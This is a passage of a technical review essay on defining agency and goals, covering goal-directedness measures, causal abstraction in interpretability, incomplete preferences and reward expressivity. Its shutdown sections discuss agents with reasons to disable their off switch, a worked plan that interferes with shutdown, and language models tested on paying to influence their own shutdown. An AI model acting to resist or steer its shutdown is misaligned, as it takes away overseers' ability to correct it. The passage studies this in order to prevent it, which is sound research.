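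| The true planner, with the sign of its input reversed | The true reward function, with its sign reversed | The person wants the opposite of what they really want, and pursues it perversely |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, because the short instruction "apply p to R" turns it into π. Short instructions also build the first three pairs in the table from π, so those three are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. For example, if π takes a million bits to describe and each instruction takes 200, then every pair that fits needs at least 999,800 bits and these three need at most 1,000,200. The fourth pair only adds two minus signs to the true pair, so it is about as simple as the true one.

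Even if a chess program's moves are easiest to describe as a search for checkmate, the shortest program for π can contain that search, and the first three pairs can use the program without treating checkmate as the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is much more complex than these. For instance, it has to specify why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The whole result assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. Within those limits, more observation can't solve the problem, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since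 they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose a mouse turns right because that is the way to the cheese. If we rearranged the maze so that turning left led to the cheese, and gave the mouse a chance to find out, it would turn left. The twitching robot would keep twitching whatever effect its twitches had, so it isn't an agent under this definition.

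Kenton and colleagues apply the definition using causal graphs with two kinds of node. Ordinary nodes represent things such as the mouse's turn and its position, and "mechanism" nodes represent the rules that determine them. An experimenter changes one rule and checks whether the rule for the mouse's turn changes in response. The same approach can separate goals from means. If the mouse cares about reaching a corridor only because it leads to cheese, the mouse should respond to changes in how to reach the corridor only while the cheese can be reached that way.

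This definition excludes systems that pursue a goal by a fixed routine. If we reverse a thermostat's wiring so that "on" cools the room, it will still switch "on" when the room is cold. The thermostat alone fails the test, but the thermostat together with an engineer who would notice and rewire it passes. Similarly, a neural network that no longer learns may fail by itself but pass if we include the training process that would have produced a different network. So the researcher has to decide where the system ends and how long it has to adapt. The definition also doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because someone who knows how a system adapts in every environment still knows only its policy.

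### Measuring goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a utility function U, let Q(s,a) be the value, according to U, of taking action a in state s. Imagine an agent that takes each action with probability

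π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a)).

If β is zero, it acts at random, and as β grows, it takes the best action more and more reliably. This family contains the most random policies that achieve each given level of expected utility, which is why they call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π with |A| actions available at each step,

MEG = max over β of E_π[Σₜ (log₂ π_β(aₜ|sₜ) − log₂(1/|A|))].

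Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions, one of which is better, and takes the better one 90% of the time. The best β makes the imaginary agent also take it 90% of the time, and the score is 0.53 bits. An agent that always takes the better action scores 1 bit, the most possible with two actions, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.

The result depends on which goal the researcher tries. Suppose three actions have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and an agent takes the first action half the time and the third action the other half. No value of β predicts this better than chance, so the score is 0. If the researcher instead tries a goal that gives the first and third actions a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0, the score rises to 0.58 bits.

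MacDermott and colleagues can also search a whole class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. If that class includes every function of the agent's own actions, the measure has the same problem as the original definition. A robot with two possible actions that always twitches gets the maximum of 1 bit per step, because the goal of twitching predicts its behavior perfectly. If the goal may concern only the robot's position, and twitching doesn't affect that, the robot scores 0. The researcher must therefore choose which variables a goal may be about. The measure also fixes the kind of planner in advance, the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann thought necessary.

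In their main experiment, MacDermott and colleagues tested policies in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. MEG fell as they made the policies act randomly more often. It also fell for the best policies when they enlarged the goal region, which made the goal easier to reach. This follows from the definition, because if almost any action achieves a goal, knowing the goal does little to help us predict what the agent will do. MEG therefore gives a low score to an agent whose goal is easy to achieve in the test environment, even if the agent would go to great lengths to achieve it elsewhere.

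### What a capable agent must know

A third approach is to define agents by what they can achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, or a choice between several sequences. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The paper proves that anyone who knows a competent agent's policy can work out approximately how its environment behaves.

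For example, suppose a robot has a button that sometimes opens a door. We ask it to press the button 100 times and get either "at most k openings" or "more than k openings". Its first move must show which one it has chosen. The robot can't influence whether a press opens the door, so it should choose the more likely outcome. If the door opens 30% of the time, a perfect robot chooses "more than k" when k is 29 or less, and "at most k" when k is 30 or more. By varying k, we can find this switching point and learn how often the door opens, without looking at the door or inside the robot.

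Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same bound if it can handle goals about nine times as long. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the first agent's bound is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so the agent may have almost no information about that event.

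When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove that this is a real exception, since even a perfect policy for goals that concern only the next state reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. A short-sighted agent only needs to know which action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 30% and 20%.

The proof does not depend on how the agent was trained or whether it is rational. It does require that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities, that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random, and that every state is reachable from every other. The last condition excludes traps, as Kosoy's regret bounds do. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption, and the average error fell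 roughly as 1/√n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes two of the theorem's less realistic restrictions by extending it to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes act at random. The theorem still excludes systems with one fixed goal, which matter more for alignment. A program that only ever tries to win at chess doesn't accept other goals, so we can't use them to query it, however good its plans are.

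Other researchers have taken the theorem as a reason to build world models deliberately. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, then trains a language model to predict what will happen in the digital environments where AI agents work. The theorem gives this project only limited support, because it implies that a sufficiently capable agent's policy already contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent has a separate part that makes predictions, or that adding one would improve it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that the term "world model" is now used much more broadly, including for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each next state,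 and their proof doesn't apply to the other kinds.

### Finding an algorithm inside a network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have met the same problem with a different definition. They want to know which algorithm a network uses. They can't tell from its outputs alone, because different algorithms can give the same outputs, so many use causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its intermediate steps to parts of the network so that changing a step has the same effect as changing the matching part.

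The standard test is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks each pair for a match and compares the results. To test whether the network uses it, we run the network on an input where both pairs match, then on one where the first pair differs. We then copy the activations that supposedly store the first pair's result from the second run into the first. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer in the first run should change from "yes" to "no". Researchers repeat this with many inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

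Knowing which part to copy is difficult because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. To handle this, Atticus Geiger and colleagues first applied a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the network's internal activity. They then swapped some of the resulting numbers and applied the function in reverse. They used linear maps, which in effect rotate the activity so that each piece of information lines up with its own set of coordinates. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

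Without that restriction, the definition excludes almost nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
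- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

The paper describes these conditions as reasonable for most networks in use, although the second and third can fail. The theorem holds, roughly, because the map can work like an enormous lookup table. Each input produces different activity, so the map can identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and write the intermediate results into whichever coordinates we plan to swap. After the swap, the reversed map can turn the altered coordinates into network activity that leads to the answer the algorithm would give, since the third condition guarantees that such activity exists. The map therefore contains the algorithm, just as the utility function in the vacuity proof contained a copy of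 the policy.

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity to test whether such a map can be found in practice, which the existence proof leaves open. They first used a small network on the matching task. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped storing the results for each pair. With a more flexible map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the storing stopped. Flexible maps also scored more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

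They then tested Pythia language models on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm answers by checking whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, including those with 31 million and 70 million parameters. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

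Even flexible maps didn't fit one proposed algorithm for the matching task, which starts by copying the first object. It scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their flexible map wasn't flexible enough, because further tests suggested that the network does store the object. In practice, a map's score depends on its capacity and training as well as on the network.

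### Whether linear maps are justified

The restriction to linear maps makes the definition informative again, and linear maps are easy to train and reverse. However, the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite much research that relies on this hypothesis, but also several studies that found information stored in other ways. Networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason why everything inside them should be linear.

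The experiment with the 410-million-parameter model gives the restriction some support. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A flexible eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. The paper describes this as suggestive but acknowledges that it can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

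Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned part of it. They have many parameters to learn it with. A rotation of 16 numbers, the size of each layer in the small network, has 120 parameters, and a rotation of 1,024 numbers has more than 500,000. Requiring a map to be linear is therefore only one way to limit what it can learn, and it may not always be strict enough.

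The same issue came up in an earlier debate about probes, which are small models that researchers train to read information from a network's activity. A complex probe may learn to produce the answer on its own instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions, but they never agreed on a solution.

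Some tests could still help to decide between kinds of map. One is to try them on untrained networks, since a kind of map that finds the algorithm there is too permissive. Another is to test a map on material unlike its training data. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names. It did well on new sentences with those names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. A map that had found how the model represents word order should have worked for the new names too.

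Richens and colleagues' procedure suggests a stricter standard. It works for every agent that meets their conditions and takes only the agent's policy as input, so nobody fits it to the environment it is supposed to recover. Researchers do, by contrast, fit an alignment map to the algorithm's own answers. If they could fix the map before choosing the algorithm, a good match would be much stronger evidence.

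These tests mostly guard against finding an algorithm that isn't there, but the linear restriction can also make researchers miss one that is. When a linear map fails, as in the third layer of the small network, the network may have discarded the information or may have stored it non-linearly. We can't find out which by using a flexible map, because it might succeed in either case. To find out how often linear maps miss something, researchers could build networks that run a known algorithm and store its intermediate results in known non-linear ways, then check which kinds of map recover the right algorithm and reject the wrong ones. The results would apply to a trained language model only if it stored information in similar ways.

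## Whether the excluded cases are the ones alignment needs: values

If a utility function can depend on anything, a definition of agency based on it rules nothing out. Restrictions fix this, but they may also exclude values that people want an AI to have, or attitudes that would make it safe. Two restrictions are so common that papers often adopt them without comment. One requires an agent to rank any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. The other requires its goal to be a sum of numbers, one for each step it takes.

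### Options that an agent cannot rank

A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences between them meet four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
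- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The continuity axiom excludes an agent that puts obeying a shutdown order above everything else, because no prize would persuade it to accept even a tiny risk of disobeying. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving up both continuity and completeness.

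In *there are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains what completeness excludes. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they are exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

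Robert Aumann, who thought completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, showed in 1962 that a utility function still exists without it. If the agent prefers X to Y, then X has the higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. Describing the agent fully requires a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers X to Y only if every function in the set gives X the higher utility. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that dropping completeness from one standard set of axioms leaves a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

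For example, suppose one function assigns 10 to the egg and 5 to the album, another assigns 5 to the egg and 10 to the album, and both assign 0.1 to a dollar. Both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone, but only the first ranks either above the album. Adding the two functions gives a single function of Aumann's kind, which assigns 15.2 to the egg with a dollar and 15 to the album, although the agent has no preference between them.

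### The money pump

Gaps seem to make an agent easy to cheat. Suppose it owns the egg, A, and has a gap between A and the album, B. It also has a gap between B and A−, the same egg slightly damaged. A trader offers to swap A for B and then B for A−. The agent has no preference against either swap, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. It may do this even if it knew about both offers from the start.

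Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to accept both trades. It can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, it would then refuse A−, and it loses nothing by refusing because it doesn't prefer A− to B.

This rule never makes a well-informed agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gives up A and must then choose between B and C. The rule excludes B only if B is worse than A. Choosing C instead would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than A, and an agent that knew the offers in advance would have kept A.

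Critics have asked how this rule differs from acquiring a preference for B over A−. Under the rule, an agent that never owned A can still choose either option, whereas an agent that preferred B would always choose B.

Alignment researchers often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will use dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't refer to dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms of expected utility theory, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

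Agents with gaps in their preferences do need new rules for handling risk, and plausible rules can conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, so the dollar seems to make the left box better. But however the coin landed, the agent doesn't prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right one. An agent with complete preferences never faces this conflict. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that an agent with gaps should prefer the left box.

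### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to solve the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a capable agent that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. An agent that expects to achieve more by running longer has a reason to disable its off switch.

Making the agent indifferent about when it stops will not work if its preferences are complete. Suppose it is indifferent between collecting one coin in a short run and collecting one coin in a long run. If it also prefers two coins to one in runs of the same length, then by transitivity it prefers a long run with two coins to a short run with one, which gives it a reason to avoid being stopped early. An agent with incomplete preferences can prefer more coins in runs of the same length and still have no preference between any short run and any long one.

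In the real world an agent can rarely choose exactly how long it will run, but it can often affect the probability of each length. Thornley therefore also wants the agent to be neutral, which means that it never gives anything up to shift probability from one length to another. Neutrality doesn't follow from the gaps in the agent's preferences alone. It also requires the assumption that an agent with no preference between two results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Violating this assumption would be like freely deciding to settle a question by tossing a coin, then paying to have the coin weighted.

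Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such preferences. A simple agent collected coins on a small grid. The run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. They grouped the runs into series of 64, divided each coin's value by the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and multiplied the result by

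0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k).

Here i is the number of the current run, N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and k is the number of possible lengths. If the agent chose the long length in seven of the first ten runs, the multiplier for the eleventh run is 0.9² = 0.81 for a long run and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't tell which run it is on, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its optimal strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect the best coins available in that length.

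Agents trained in the usual way nearly always pressed the button, while agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time. The new-reward agents collected 90% of the value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the others, and took about as long to train.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, repeated this with neural networks and tested them on grids they had not seen. The new agents scored 11% or 18% higher than the usual ones on coins collected for the chosen length, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random made the networks less likely to overfit.

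A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, will accept lower scores to make an early shutdown less likely. In one question, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. It can spend time to change the chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised expected score would spend the time. A neutral model would not, because its draft would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

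After the new training, the average probability that Qwen gave to influencing shutdown fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's fell from 42% to 23%. For both models, paying to influence shutdown had been the most likely answer on more than half the questions, and this dropped to fewer than 1%. The models had trained only on questions with certain outcomes, so this is some evidence that neutrality follows from the gaps, as Thornley expects. But a neutral agent would never pay, so the models are not fully neutral. The questions also stated all the odds and costs, so the results are much weaker evidence about an agent that discovers for itself, during a long task, that it could block its own shutdown.

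In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this training can greatly reduce what an agent achieves, and that the measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the same length of run. If the button led to 1,000 coins and the alternative to 1, an agent that pressed it half the time would collect about 500 on average and still get a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, but they chose it because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. They expect a neutral agent in an uncertain world to act roughly like a utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down.

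Thorstad also doubts that agents with complete preferences would resist shutdown when it mattered. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that prefers to keep running may stop when people ask it to, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, or because the AI cares about what people want. Thornley and colleagues reply that this requires the AI to have the right goals already. They want gaps in the AI's preferences as a backup in case its goals turn out wrong.

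### Whether an agent would close its own gaps

Incomplete preferences are useful for safety only if they last. Wentworth once thought financial markets showed that they could. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes a puzzle about markets. It is very hard to extract free money from a market, so the coherence arguments imply that the market should maximise a utility function. But economists had shown that even an ideal market may have no representative agent (here, a single utility function that accounts for what the whole market does).

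A market's prices depend on how wealth is divided among its traders. Suppose Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple shares and the rest in Google, and Bob does the reverse. The market has equal numbers of Apple and Google shares. If Ann and Bob are equally rich, one Apple share costs the same as one Google share. If Ann has five sixths of the wealth, an Apple share costs twice as much. The market holds the same shares in both cases but exchanges them at different rates, so no utility function of its total holdings can describe it. Earlier trades determine how rich Ann is, and so which rate applies.

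Wentworth concluded that a market, or a committee whose members can each veto a change, was a better model of some agents than a single utility function. Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded him that he had overlooked contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell explain the argument using two people who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. The table shows how much each person values the three relevant toppings.

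| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. They refuse both offers, so David's average is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

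If one offer is more common than the other, they can randomise. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80%. If David always gave up his veto, his average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. But if he gives it up with a probability of one quarter, they have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni replaces all the mushroom, and his average rises to 2.8.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps of this kind has a reason to fill them, and will do so until it maximises a single utility function. They present this as a sketch, not a full proof, and it assumes, for example, that John and David expect the same offers. They also point out that if real markets have no representative agent, someone should be able to earn money by arranging the missing contracts. But contracts cost money to write and enforce, which weakens that inference. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite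 proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know something the other doesn't, no way of bargaining can guarantee every trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises it.

Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid such losses without completing its preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans and never picks one that is worse than another available plan. Petersen proves that this agent never foreseeably ends up worse off, even under uncertainty. To show that the agent's preferences remain incomplete, Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary.

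Options that the agent didn't foresee can make some later choices less arbitrary, but Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. If the options fall into several groups, and the agent can compare options within a group but not across groups, then its choice will always remain arbitrary among at least one option from each group.

Wentworth answered that what the agent does after choosing its plan is exactly what matters for shutdown. An agent that arbitrarily picked a plan in which it keeps running might then stop anyone from switching it off. He also worried that an agent might trade between cases where it is shut down and cases where it isn't, as John and David do with their vetoes.

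For example, suppose an agent will get one of two tasks, with equal probability. On the first task it scores 9 if people shut it down early and 2 if they shut it down late. On the second it scores 1 if they shut it down early and 10 if they shut it down late. If each task ends early half the time, the agent's average score is 5 when shutdown is early and 6 when it is late. Now suppose the agent arranges to be shut down early on the first task and late on the second. Early shutdown is as likely overall as before, but the average scores rise to 9 and 10. Both averages are higher, so even a neutral agent that compares whole plans prefers the one that interferes with its shutdown.

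Petersen agreed that such an agent would be dangerous, and said that other conditions in Thornley's proposal were meant to prevent it. But Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met all the conditions would behave. The two did agree on what the shutdown problem requires. An agent should give up nothing to cause or prevent shutdown, but should still be willing to give something up for better results within either outcome. Wentworth realised during the exchange that no ordinary utility maximiser can do this. Completeness therefore excludes a case that alignment may need, though nobody has shown that a capable agent would keep such preferences.

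### Goals as sums of rewards

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, researchers usually define goals even more narrowly. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this must reject goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale, so the hypothesis includes completeness. Researchers also usually assume that rewards are Markov, meaning that each one depends only on the current state and action.

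Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks Markov rewards can express. They considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures. They also gave fast algorithms for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists.

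*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if only one policy is acceptable, a designer can simply reward the agent for following it. Difficulties can arise when several policies are acceptable. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two doors and locks or unlocks each one as it arrives. One door should be locked for security and the other unlocked as an exit, but it doesn't matter which is which. The state records only which door the robot is at. Let a be "lock" and b be "unlock", and let ab be the policy of locking door 1 and unlocking door 2. The acceptable policies are ab and ba.

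The robot's actions don't affect which door it visits next, so the number of visits to each door is the same under every policy. Let d₁ and d₂ be the expected numbers of visits, with later visits counting for less if rewards are discounted. The value of a policy that does x at door 1 and y at door 2 is

V(xy) = d₁r(1,x) + d₂r(2,y).

It follows that

V(ab) + V(ba) = d₁[r(1,a) + r(1,b)] + d₂[r(2,a) + r(2,b)] = V(aa) + V(bb).

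If ab and ba were both better than aa and bb, the left side would be larger than the right. Since the two sides are equal, no Markov reward can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

Michael Bowling and colleagues identified exactly what the reward hypothesis assumes in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They start from preferences over histories and add one axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Let A and B be two possible futures, and let t be a single step that could come before either. In terms of utility, the new axiom requires

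u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ[u(A) − u(B)],

where γ is the discount applied after that step. With no discounting, γ is 1, and the agent doesn't care whether a coin toss gives it "t, then A" or B, or instead gives it "t, then B" or A. Preferences that satisfy all five axioms are exactly those that a Markov reward can express.

The preferences in the door example violate the new axiom. Let A be locking the second door and B be unlocking it. If the robot has just locked the first door, B is better, so the left side is negative. If it has just unlocked the first door, A is better, so the left side is positive. The right side can't be negative in one case and positive in the other, because its bracket is the same in both and γ can't be negative. The axiom therefore rules out goals in which an earlier action changes which later one is better. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* lets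 a step multiply the value of everything after it as well as add a reward, but a positive multiplier can't reverse a preference either.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2023 that Markov rewards also can't express most tasks that involve an attitude to risk or several objectives. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its final wealth, which makes it cautious when it is poor. At its last step, it can take £40 or accept a 50% chance of £100. If it has nothing so far, the £40 gives √40 ≈ 6.3 and the gamble gives an expected 5, so it takes the £40. If it already has £1,000, the £40 gives √1,040 ≈ 32.25 and the gamble gives an expected 32.39, so it gambles. A reward that doesn't depend on the agent's savings can't produce both choices.

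The usual way to combine several objectives is to add them up with fixed weights. Suppose an expedition can bring back 10 units of food and no water, 10 units of water and no food, or 4 units of each. It needs both, so its goal is to maximize the smaller of the two amounts, and the mixed load is best. But no fixed weights rank the mixed load first, because if food has weight w and water has weight 1 − w, the mixed load scores 4 while one of the others scores at least 5.

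*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) connects these limits to shutdown. If a payoff function can't express everything a person wants, an AI that avoids shutdown to increase its payoff may be acting against that person's wishes, even when the function is the best available.

### What a longer memory can express

All three goals can be expressed if the state records more of the past. For the robot, the state only needs to add its action at the last door, which doubles the number of states from two to four. The robot can then receive a reward of 1 whenever its new action is different. For the cautious agent, the state needs to include the running total, M. A step that changes the total from M to M′ can then earn a reward of √M′ − √M, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. For the expedition, the state needs to include running totals of both food and water.

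If the state contains the whole history, a reward can express any goal that assigns a number to each finite history and aims for the highest expected value. The designer gives the whole number as reward at the end. The Markov restriction therefore loses no generality for such goals, but the conversion can make learning much harder. A robot that chooses between two actions has more than a million possible histories after 20 steps, and it never returns to the same one within a run, so it can't learn about a state by visiting it again. If the designer allows every function of history, the definition also goes back to ruling out no behaviour.

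Researchers therefore look for ways to add only the memory a task needs. One way is to use a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks a few relevant events and sets the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express the ranking in the door example, as can linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches state A". But temporal logic can't express some rankings that Markov rewards can, so switching to it excludes new cases.

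Another option is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can characterise it. In the door example, one reward could count how often the robot locks a door and another how often it unlocks one, with a minimum for each. Both acceptable policies meet the two minimums, while "always lock" and "always unlock" each miss one. The robot needs no extra memory, but the designer no longer has a single number to maximise, and most learning algorithms need one.

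A better memory doesn't remove the completeness requirement, because a single utility function still ranks all histories, however detailed. Such a function also can't express a goal about the probabilities themselves. If a short run is worth s and a long run is worth l, a fair coin toss between them is worth (s + l)/2, which can't exceed both s and l. So no reward for individual runs can make an agent strictly prefer the coin toss to both runs.

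Thornley and colleagues got around this by making the reward depend on earlier runs that the agent can't remember. The reward is still a single number, but it doesn't describe what they want the finished agent to care about, so a reward can help train an attitude that no reward could define.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that relaxing these axioms would not be enough, because preferences are not an adequate account of human values. Two people may both refuse to eat meat, one for health and the other for the sake of animals. Their choices may be identical until someone offers them lab-grown meat, and a list of their past preferences would not tell an AI how either would respond. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people's values may be incommensurable, that a rational agent need not maximise expected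 utility, and that expected utility theory cannot determine which preferences are acceptable. They would instead align an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards.

The proposal covers much that a utility function leaves out, but proving anything about it is harder. No one has yet proved a theorem about when an agent meets the standards of a role, or about what happens to those standards when a powerful optimiser searches for loopholes in them.

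The best defence of utility functions starts from the fact that people have to make trade-offs even if they think their values can't be compared. Suppose a health service spends £1 million to save one life in one department, while another department turns down treatments that would each save a life for £100,000. Moving the £1 million would save ten lives instead of one. A manager who says that the two departments' patients can't be compared has still made a trade-off, and nine more people die as a result. The same argument applies whenever an agent makes many choices between the same goods, and is essentially the one for John and David's contract. Defenders can add that a utility function may depend on anything, including promises and reasons, and that theorists who give up completeness still describe the agent with a set of utility functions.

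This is a strong argument for using a consistent rate of exchange between things we want more of. It doesn't show what the rate should be, or that everything should have one. The health service wants to save lives in both departments, so it gains by comparing them. Thornley doesn't want an agent to value either a longer or a shorter run, and a rate of exchange between running time and results would give it a reason to interfere with its off switch.

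## Whether results survive when a restriction is lifted: economics and computation

Nobody yet knows which theorems about utility maximisers would still hold for capable agents with gaps in their preferences. Economists and computer scientists have lifted some of their own restrictions, sometimes after decades, so we can check what happened to the results.

### Growth on a knife-edge

Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) gives a rule for choosing which false assumptions to make in a theory. Every theory makes some, and the skill is in choosing ones to which the results are not very sensitive. Only crucial assumptions, those on which the results depend sensitively, need to be reasonably realistic. The same assumption can be crucial for one question and harmless for another. David Ricardo could ignore transport costs when explaining why countries trade, but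 Johann Heinrich von Thünen could not, because he was studying how distance from a city affects what farmers grow.

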